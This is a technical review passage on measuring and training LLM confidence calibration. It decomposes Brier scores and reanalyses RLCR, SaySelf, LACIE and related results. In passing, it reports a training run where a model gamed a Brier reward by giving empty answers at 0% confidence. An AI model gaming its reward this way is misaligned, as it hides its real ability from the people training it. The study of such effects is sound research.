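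Ties are common because models state the same few values so often. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 and traces them to the 3% to 13% of answers on which the models stated less than their maximum confidence. An AUROC of 0.65 can come from doubts about a few wrong answers rather than modest discrimination across all answers. For example, a model could get 0.65 by answering 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, expressing doubt about 30 of the 100 wrong answers, and stating 100% confidence on everything else. It would never doubt a correct answer, but it would still state full confidence in 70 wrong ones.

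### Recovering REL and RES from a published table

UNC follows directly from accuracy. ECE gives limits on REL, and Murphy's identity, rearranged, then gives limits on RES:

UNC = a(1 − a)

ECE² ≤ REL ≤ ECE

RES = UNC + REL − Brier

The lower limit on REL holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The upper limit holds because no gap is larger than 1, so squaring a gap can't make it larger. RES must also lie between 0 and UNC, which sometimes narrows the range.

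For Models A and B, ECE is zero, so REL is zero and the recovered RES is exact. For Model C, REL could be anywhere from 0.087 to 0.295, which puts RES between 0.048 and its ceiling of 0.24. That range includes the true value, 0.09, but it also includes most other possible values. The method works best on well-calibrated models. With an ECE of 0.03, the limits on REL are about 0.03 apart.

A reader who knows the largest gap in any group, g, can narrow the range further, because REL is at most g × ECE. For example, if ECE is 0.03 and g is 0.2, REL is at most 0.006. Many papers plot accuracy against stated confidence, and readers can estimate g from the plot.

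*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 0.909 on 99 trivia questions, and that its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.0422, an ECE of 0.0286 and an AUROC of 0.956. These figures give a UNC of 0.083 and a RES between 0.041 and 0.069, which is between half and five-sixths of the maximum. This is good discrimination, but the figures are rough because the model got only nine questions wrong.

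The same table also covers P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. DeepSeek's P(True) was far too low on average, with a Brier score of 0.132 and an ECE of 0.133. Under the formula, these values are compatible with any RES from zero to the maximum. But P(True) ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920. When calibration is this poor, AUROC measures discrimination better than anything a reader can calculate from the other columns.

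#### When the upper limit holds

REL can't exceed ECE if both are computed from the same groups, but it can if ECE uses wide bins and REL uses exact confidence values. For example, the model that states 85% and 95% the wrong way round has an ECE of 0 with five bins, but a REL of 0.01 when its two values stay separate. If the evaluator labels each bin with its average confidence rather than its midpoint, merging groups can lower ECE but never raise it, so the square of a binned ECE is still a lower limit on the exact REL.

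Most published ECEs use bins. If REL is binned too, both limits hold again, but the recovered RES then includes the remainder from variation within the bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe preferred this version of RES.

The leftover is often small. With ten equal-width bins, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that the three terms differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, and by at most 0.001 for a probe (a small predictor trained on the model's internal activity). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI forecasting agents, reports a leftover of up to about 0.002 and says it can't exceed the variance of the forecasts within bins. That isn't true in general, because the covariance between forecast and outcome within a bin also contributes. For Model C in five bins, the variance is 0.009 and the leftover is 0.048.

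Rounding also makes RES less precise. A Brier score printed as 0.17 could be anything from 0.165 to 0.175, and that range of 0.01 is large when RES may be only 0.03 or 0.04.

#### Why averages over datasets don't work

Many papers report only averages over several datasets, and the recovery method fails on these averages because UNC isn't linear in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one dataset and 30% of the time on another of the same size, and always gives its accuracy on the dataset as its confidence. Its confidence never varies within a dataset, so RES is 0 and AUROC is 0.5 on each. The averages are (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15 for the Brier score, 0 for ECE, and 60% for accuracy.

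Putting these averages into the formulas gives a UNC of 0.24 and a RES of 0.09, although there is no discrimination on either dataset. The error equals the variance in accuracy between the datasets. If a paper reports accuracy for each dataset, the reader can avoid the error by calculating UNC for each one and then averaging the results.

Averaged AUROCs also need careful interpretation. Del and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.713 for stated confidence across three mathematics tasks, two with more than 1,300 problems each and one with 60. The average weights the tasks equally, so the 60-problem task affects it as much as either of the larger ones. It also differs from the AUROC of all the answers pooled together, which would also compare right answers from one task with wrong answers from another.

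### Knowing which questions are hard

Combining those two datasets would give exactly Model B's numbers, with an AUROC of 0.8125. The model's confidence separates the easy dataset from the hard one, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either. Similarly, within a single dataset, confidence can separate easy questions from hard ones without separating right and wrong answers to the same question.

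Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions, each with a random difficulty d drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each question they simulated ten answers, each with a probability of 1 − d of being right. One confidence estimator gave every answer to a question the same confidence, 1 − d. They compared it with three others: an oracle that knew which answers were right, an estimator that always stated 50%, and one that stated 100% with probability 1 − d and 0% otherwise.

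| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| States 1 − d | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random 0% or 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The estimator that ignores the answer does well on every measure. The paper calls its ECE perfect, and in theory it is exactly zero. If p = 1 − d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, and the AUROC is 5/6. Even the random estimator gets an AUROC of 0.67, which is higher than the average of 0.627 that Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-4, though real questions may not be spread so evenly over difficulty.

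To see what such an estimator lacks, let p_q be the model's chance of answering question q correctly. The law of total variance divides UNC into two parts:

UNC = Var(p_q) + average of p_q(1 − p_q)

Var(p_q) is the variation in accuracy between questions and the most RES that an estimator can achieve using only the question. The second part is the variation between answers to the same question, and reducing it requires information about the particular answer. In the simulation the parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so perfect knowledge of difficulty explains only a third of the uncertainty. *CALIBER* makes the corresponding distinction between the chance of success given the question alone and the chance that an answer is right given the question, the reasoning and the answer.

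Xia and colleagues also tested a real estimator of the first kind, a predictor trained on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer exists. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it averaged an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82 over 11 models. Stated confidence, which comes with the answer, had an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66. A predictor that used the state at the end of the answer had an AUROC of 0.88, slightly better than the first predictor.

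They seem to go too far in concluding that confidence which doesn't depend on the answer is uninformative in practice. Someone who receives one answer per question mostly wants to know whether to trust it, and the question's difficulty helps them judge that. In the simulation, a user who accepted only the easier half of the questions would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, knowing which questions it gets wrong is the same as knowing which answers are wrong. Difficulty is useless only for choosing between different answers to the same question.

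#### Choosing between answers to the same question

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) studies a method that samples several answers to a question and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The paper pairs right and wrong answers to the same question and measures how often the right one has higher confidence. Its formula gives ties no credit, so the figures aren't directly comparable with AUROC. The paper also adjusts the scale of each confidence signal to fit the data before computing ECE and Brier scores.

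| Signal | ECE | Brier | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Plain-vote samples matched by 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, yes or no | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Of these three signals, the one with the best ECE was the least useful in the vote, and the one with the best Brier score came second. How well each signal ranked answers to the same question correctly predicted their order of usefulness. These results are averages over models and datasets, but they fit the argument well, because knowing how hard a question is doesn't help in a vote on that question.

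An ordinary AUROC contains very little information about this ability. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first are right and all ten have a score of 1; one answer to the second is right and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 for the twenty answers together and 0.5 for each question alone. In general, the pooled figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of pair:

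AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N_same is the number of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on mathematics and science questions, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. For one of their scores, A_same was 0.583, A_diff was 0.801, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Most evaluations of stated confidence use one answer per question, so they contain no same-question pairs.

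These scores come from token probabilities, so the figures don't carry over directly to stated confidence. Among answers to the same question, the score separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.615, averaged over questions that had both. When two questions differed in accuracy, it ranked them correctly 74.0% of the time. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which count only towards the second. Without those questions, the second figure fell to 66.6%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

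Zhang and colleagues tested whether stated confidence only reflects how difficult a question is. They ran four models on nine benchmarks and, for each model, measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other three solved it. When they compared only answers to equally difficult questions, the average AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.765 to 0.736. It fell more on olympiad mathematics, from 0.845 to 0.746, and didn't fall on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. So difficulty that other models share doesn't explain most of the discrimination in stated confidence. That discrimination could still come from a model's sense of which questions are hard for it in particular. Separating this from an ability to recognise its own wrong answers would require several answers from the same model to each question.

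## What the RLCR experiments improved

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) subtracts a Brier penalty from the RLVR reward. In theory, the model maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct. Damani and colleagues released the method in July 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They report accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for each dataset, so we can decompose their results.

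MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that RLCR cut calibration error "by up to 90 percent" without losing accuracy. This matches the HotpotQA result, where ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Most of that improvement required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although RLCR also improved discrimination.

### Training data and baselines

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that had not been tuned to follow instructions. They trained it with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

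One set of models trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. The researchers kept both in for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. A second set of models trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. These problems all had numerical answers, which a program can mark reliably, and another open model had solved each at most 70% of the time.

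The main comparison is with RLVR. Four other baselines kept the RLVR model's answers but obtained confidence in other ways. Two used a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer was right, one used a probe on the RLVR model's internal state, and one used the answer's token probability.

### Decomposing the HotpotQA result

The main HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, all with both necessary paragraphs present.

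| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLVR + classifier (squared error) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| RLVR + probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| RLVR + token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

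The decompositions below are calculated from these rounded figures, so a RES value could be off by 0.005 or more. The RLVR model's accuracy gives it a UNC of 0.233. The model stated between 90% and 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its REL is close to the square of its ECE, or 0.137. Its RES is then zero.

RLCR's UNC is 0.235. If its REL is at the lower limit of 0.001, its RES is 0.026, or 11% of the maximum. If its REL is at the upper limit of 0.03, its RES is 0.055. The lower RES is more likely, because Damani and colleagues' plot shows that accuracy closely matches stated confidence across the range.

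| Confidence | REL | RES | UNC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR's own | 0.137 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.37 |
| "63%" on every RLVR answer | 0 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| RLCR's own | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.235 | 0.21 |

The middle row is Model A again. Someone who knew that the RLVR model was right 63% of the time could write "63%" beside every answer, and the Brier score would fall from 0.37 to 0.233 without any training. That drop of 0.137 is about 86% of the 0.16 improvement from RLCR. The constant would also reduce ECE to zero, a larger reduction than the headline figure.

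Unlike the constant, RLCR's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. Its AUROC was 0.69 ± 0.04, compared with 0.50 for RLVR. Its confidence varied from answer to answer, with many values between 40% and 80%. RLCR therefore improved both calibration and discrimination on HotpotQA, but better calibration accounts for most of the change in the Brier score.

The classifiers did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66, which are within the margin of error of RLCR's. RLCR's main advantage on this test was therefore that it needed one model instead of two.

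In the table, ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points towards a confidence that was already too high. On datasets outside the training data, average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. MIT EECS quotes Isha Puri, one of the two lead researchers, as saying that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration, which matches the average for those datasets but not the HotpotQA result.

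### Was the information already in the RLVR model?

The RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the same model's token probability had the highest AUROC in the table. So the model's outputs already contained information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

ECE can't tell us how much information that was. With an ECE of 0.36, RES could be anywhere from 0.003 to its maximum of 0.233. AUROC gives a better lower limit:

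RES ≥ 3 × UNC² × (2 × AUROC − 1)²

The limit can be derived by drawing two answers at random and subtracting the accuracy of the lower-confidence answer's group from that of the higher-confidence answer's group, counting ties as zero. The average of this difference is 2 × UNC × (2 × AUROC − 1). It can't exceed the average absolute difference in accuracy between the two groups, which for any distribution is at most 2/√3 times the standard deviation of group accuracy. That standard deviation is the square root of RES, so rearranging gives the limit for any AUROC of at least 0.5.

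For token probability the limit is 0.032, so recalibration could bring its Brier score down to about 0.20, against 0.21 for RLCR. The two AUROCs are too close to show which signal ranks answers better, and a recalibration fitted on one set of questions would do slightly worse on another. Still, recalibrating token probability takes little compute and uses a number the RLVR model already produces, and it might have matched RLCR in this test.

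In two other training runs by Damani and colleagues, calibration and discrimination changed by very different amounts. In the first, they took the finished RLVR model and trained only its written analysis and confidence, using the Brier penalty alone. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had roughly learned its overall accuracy but had learned little about which of its answers were correct. Its Brier score of 0.24 is about what it would get by stating 62% confidence in every answer.

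The RLCR paper suggests that the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The run doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a Brier penalty can fix most of the miscalibration while leaving discrimination close to chance. With the same penalty applied to the whole output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gets a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

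In the second run, the model earned half a point for declining to answer. The researchers then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Discrimination had improved noticeably, with an AUROC of 0.61, but calibration was still poor, with an ECE of 0.31.

### Missing evidence

RLCR discriminated better on a test set built like its training data, in which two thirds of the questions lacked at least one necessary paragraph. On this set of 500 questions, its accuracy was 44.4%, its AUROC 0.80, its Brier score 0.19 and its ECE 0.08. Its RES was at least 0.066, more than a quarter of the maximum of 0.247, compared with about 11% of the maximum when all the evidence was present.

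Much of what the model learned from RLCR may therefore be how to notice missing evidence. In one example, the researchers removed the relevant paragraphs from a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and noted that the text mentioned his French and Italian films but not his nationality. The RLVR model answered "American". The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact-match grading would mark both answers wrong. A model trained with this grading has to account for how answers are graded as well as the facts, so some of its doubt may be about wording.

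### Six datasets outside the training data

Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TriviaQA (general trivia), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice everyday reasoning), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). RLVR's AUROC was 0.50 on all six, so its RES was about zero.

Averaged over the six datasets, RLCR has an accuracy of 56.2%, a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.21. Decomposing each dataset separately gives lower limits on RES that average 0.017. Putting the averages into the formulas instead would give a lower limit of 0.08, but most of that comes from differences in accuracy between the datasets. The last column of the table below uses the higher of the limits from ECE and AUROC.

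| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC | RLCR Brier | UNC | RES at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.238 | 0.042 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.079 | 0.004 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.036 |
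| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.118 | 0.018 |

A constant confidence equal to RLCR's accuracy would score UNC. RLCR clearly beats that score only on TriviaQA. It roughly ties on MATH-500 and does worse on the other four datasets because its REL is larger than its RES on them. On SimpleQA, its REL is at least 0.135.

On TriviaQA, as on HotpotQA, RLCR had a lower Brier score than RLVR mainly because of REL, which accounted for about 0.14 of the 0.18 difference. On GSM8K, by contrast, ECE was 0.20 for both models, and the Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.14 because RLCR answered more questions correctly and discriminated better. The rise in accuracy from 80.1% to 86.3% accounts for about 0.04 of that fall.

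On CommonsenseQA, RLCR had worse calibration than RLVR but better discrimination. ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.30, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. Damani and colleagues call RLVR's good calibration there spurious, since the model states 85–100% confidence on everything and happened to be right about 90% of the time on this dataset. They are right, but the same reasoning applies to RLCR on HotpotQA, because a model can get a low ECE on one dataset when its typical confidence happens to be close to its accuracy there.

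RLCR's typical confidence doesn't seem to differ enough between hard and easy datasets. Its accuracy is 12% on SimpleQA, so its ECE of 0.34 there must come mostly from overconfidence. Its accuracy is 91% on CommonsenseQA, so its ECE of 0.30 there must come mostly from underconfidence. If all the gaps between confidence and accuracy ran in those directions, average confidence would be about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 percentage points, compared with 79 for accuracy.

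A constant set to each dataset's accuracy is a demanding comparison, because a user facing new kinds of question doesn't know the accuracy in advance. A user who knew only the HotpotQA result could instead assign 63% confidence to every RLVR answer on all six datasets. This would give an average Brier score of about 0.26 and an average ECE of about 0.24, compared with 0.46 on both measures for RLVR and 0.21 on both for RLCR. The fixed 63% therefore gives about four fifths of RLCR's average improvement in Brier score and slightly more of its improvement in ECE.

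Nearly half of RLCR's remaining advantage over that constant comes from SimpleQA, where the model states lower confidence than on the other datasets. This discrimination between datasets would help a user whose questions come from many sources, but AUROC doesn't measure it when computed separately for each dataset.

RLCR also ranked answers better than the classifiers did outside the training data, with an average AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58 and 0.60. The difference was clearest on TriviaQA, where RLCR scored 0.73 and both classifiers scored 0.57. Token probability did better than RLCR on the two mathematics datasets (0.79 and 0.78) but no better than chance on trivia. RLCR seems more dependable when the type of question changes, which is better evidence for the method than the fall in ECE.

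### Mathematics

For the Big-Math models, Damani and colleagues added a second version of RLCR. The ordinary version wrote vague analyses of its uncertainty that rarely mentioned particular steps. They therefore had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions, and fine-tuned the base model on these before reinforcement learning. The examples contained no confidence values. On 1,000 held-out Big-Math problems, the results were:

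| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | RES at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 68.8% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 68.8% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| RLCR | 68.7% | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning | 70.5% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.059 |

Giving every RLVR answer the same confidence, 68.8%, would score 0.215, about three quarters of the way from RLVR's 0.32 to RLCR's 0.18. Discrimination contributed more here than on HotpotQA, especially after the fine-tuning. The separate classifier had the highest AUROC, but its lead over the fine-tuned version is within the margin of error.

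The fine-tuning helped discrimination more reliably than calibration. On MATH-500 it raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.81 but worsened ECE from 0.12 to 0.16. On GSM8K, where every trained model was right about 90% of the time, ordinary RLCR had a worse ECE than RLVR (0.12 against 0.05) but a better AUROC (0.63 against 0.47).

Discrimination carried over to other datasets less well after training on mathematics than after training on HotpotQA. With mathematics training, RLCR's AUROC averaged 0.60 over five datasets outside mathematics, compared with 0.52 for RLVR. On SimpleQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.52 and its ECE was 0.54. Training on questions with missing evidence may teach a more general kind of doubt than training on mathematics, but the two sets of models also differed in prompts and learning rates.

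The fine-tuned version averaged an AUROC of 0.66 on those five datasets, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. It often reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but AUROC fell to 0.62 and average ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Some of its apparent skill at recognising errors may have come from recognising errors that a change of prompt could remove.

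### How much the written analysis contributes

Damani and colleagues tested whether the written analysis matters by prompting the trained RLCR model to skip it and, separately, prompting the RLVR model to write one.

| Method on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Tokens | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
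| RLVR | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reward made far more difference than the analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR kept most of its improvement and used fewer than half the tokens. The comparison includes no AUROC, and the ECE limits are too wide to show how much of the 0.02 loss in the Brier score came from poorer discrimination. The model tested had also written analyses throughout training, so a model trained without them might do worse.

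The researchers also tested whether the analysis contains information that the solution lacks. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, either from RLVR's solutions or from RLCR's solutions and analyses with the stated confidence removed. At the two smaller sizes, the classifiers trained with analyses did better. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds did about equally well, so a sufficiently capable classifier could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution alone.

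### Voting with stated confidence

All the results so far use one answer per question. Damani and colleagues also used stated confidence to choose among several answers to the same question, which comes closest to testing whether RLCR separates the right ones from the wrong ones. They either took the answer with the highest confidence or held a vote weighted by confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than the highest-confidence answer, a plain majority vote, and two methods based on token probability.

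The gain from weighting votes by confidence has to come from differences in confidence among answers to the same question, so it is evidence that the model's confidence reflects more than the question's difficulty. Damani and colleagues explain the gain as a benefit of calibration, but a model that states 60% for everything gives each vote the same weight. The weighted vote then becomes a plain majority vote, however well calibrated the 60% is. They show the gain only as curves, which makes its size hard to judge.

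The model's confidence varied more across 16 attempts at a question than across 16 analyses of one fixed solution, so it depends partly on the solution. On HotpotQA, its confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can be right. On the other datasets shown, the total was often higher.

### Other starting models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on two more models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.38 and 0.51 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.36 and 0.53. The AUROC of 0.69 in the main experiment therefore looks like the high end of what RLCR achieves on this dataset. Neither model's Brier score on HotpotQA (0.24 for OLMo and 0.28 for Qwen3-8B) beat the score it would get by always stating a confidence equal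 to its accuracy. On the six outside datasets, discrimination improved more consistently, and average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.65 for OLMo and from 0.62 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B.

In a separate experiment, described in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, training Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with a similar reward failed to improve even calibration. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. AUROC moved between 0.66 and 0.75 with no clear trend. The researchers had done little tuning and present this only as evidence that calibration was not easy to achieve in their set-up. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can't reward confidence values that the model almost never states, a problem examined in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

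## What the other training methods of 2024 and 2025 improved

RLCR and the main methods of 2024 train a model's answers and its confidence together, though in different ways. When this training changes the answers, accuracy and UNC also change, so the AUROCs before and after training measure how well confidence ranks two different sets of errors. Two methods from 2025 train only the confidence, on answers the model has already written. This keeps UNC fixed, and any rise in AUROC must come from the change in confidence.

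Most papers on these methods report ECE and AUROC but no Brier score, so Murphy's identity can't give RES. Accuracy and AUROC still put limits on it. The lower limit is the one used for RLCR, 3 × UNC² × (2 × AUROC − 1)². The upper limit is

RES ≤ UNC × (2 × AUROC − 1)

The upper limit on RES comes from comparing the group accuracies of two answers drawn at random. RES is half the average squared difference between those accuracies. No difference is larger than 1, so squaring can't enlarge it, and RES is at most half the average absolute difference. If accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises, half the average absolute difference is UNC × (2 × AUROC − 1), which is the upper limit. For Model B, the two limits are 0.068 and 0.15, and the true RES is 0.09.

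### The methods of 2024

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Mistral-7B in two stages. In the first, they sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped responses with similar meanings. A correct response became the training target, and its group's share of the 100 samples became its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, so an answer that came up 70 times got a 7. GPT-4 compared the conflicting responses and wrote a first-person explanation of the model's uncertainty. Mistral-7B then learned to reproduce the answer, the explanation and the confidence. Xu and colleagues dropped every question without a correct response, so the training data for this stage contained no wrong answers.

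The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − 2(y − c)²

where c is the stated confidence and y the outcome, as in the Brier score. This is a doubled Brier penalty subtracted from 1, so for a given answer the model earns most by stating the true probability. It appeared more than a year before RLCR. Unlike RLCR, it pays nothing extra for being right, and a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns as much as a right one at 100%.

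Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is c(2p − 1), which is highest at 100% confidence when p is above 50% and at 0% confidence when p is below 50%.

Their measure of calibration has the same flaw. They call it ECE, but their formula averages |y − c| over individual answers instead of comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. Model A scores 0.48 on this measure and Model C scores 0.364, although A is perfectly calibrated and C is badly overconfident. The trained model got 35.9% of HotpotQA questions right and scored 0.356 on this measure. It would have scored 0.359 if it had stated 0% confidence in every answer.

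On TruthfulQA, the error was 0.337. At the model's accuracy, giving every answer the same confidence would have produced an error of at least 0.465. If the error was computed with the printed formula, the model's average confidence must have been at least 25 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Averaged over six datasets, the error was 0.531 for the untrained model, 0.365 after the supervised stage and 0.341 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement. Accuracy also rose, from 42% to 58% on average, so some of the fall in error may be unrelated to confidence.

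Xu and colleagues found better evidence of discrimination on a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The untrained model's average confidence was 76% on answerable questions and 67% on unanswerable ones. After training, the averages were 74% and 50%.

They also report that SaySelf improved AUROC over every method they compared it with. The gains were much smaller when Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three newer models with SaySelf and tested them on five datasets with the ordinary ECE. Average ECE fell by about 0.03 on each model. Average AUROC stayed at 0.592 on Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.616 to 0.619 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.522 to 0.574 on Ministral-8B. Li and colleagues were testing a competing method, so more careful training with SaySelf might have done better.

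#### Training a model to be believed when it is right

People also infer confidence from tone and detail. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to calibrate the impression an answer makes on a listener. A speaker model answers a question at some length. A listener model then reads the response with the answer itself blanked out and gives a probability of accepting it, which a threshold turns into a decision to accept or reject.

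Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method ranks four outcomes by whether the answer is right and whether a listener accepts it. Accepted right answers and rejected wrong answers rank equally as best, rejected right answers are worse, and accepted wrong answers are worst. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and paired better outcomes with worse ones, which gave about 14,000 pairs. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. Some pairs set a right answer against a wrong one, so the training affects the answers as well as the confidence.

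Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured AUROC and ECE on the listener's probability of accepting, because the speaker doesn't have to state a number. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B, from 0.57 to 0.72 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. For the same models, in that order, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12, from 0.19 to 0.12 and from 0.27 to 0.14. Their ECE weights every bin equally, regardless of how many answers it holds, so it can't be used to bound REL.

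The trained models also declined to answer far more often. The rate rose from 1% to 25% for Mistral-7B, and from 13% to about a third for the two Llama models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues leave these responses out of ECE. If AUROC counts them as wrong answers that the listener rejects, they explain part of its rise. They probably don't explain all of it, because AUROC also rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, while its rate of declining rose only from 3% to 8%.

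Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). If "accept" and "reject" are treated as two levels of confidence, AUROC rises from 0.54 to 0.70 after training, and RES rises from 0.002 to 0.041. These numbers are rough because there were fewer than 80 questions per model, and some of the rejected responses may have been "I don't know". Still, they are close to the figures for the model listener, which suggests that the speaker hadn't just learned the quirks of one listener.

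#### Correcting the reward model

Many developers train chat models with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues found that these reward models favour answers with high stated confidence. Training on those scores raises the chat model's stated confidence. The paper also proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes both as rewarding answers whose confidence agrees with their correctness.

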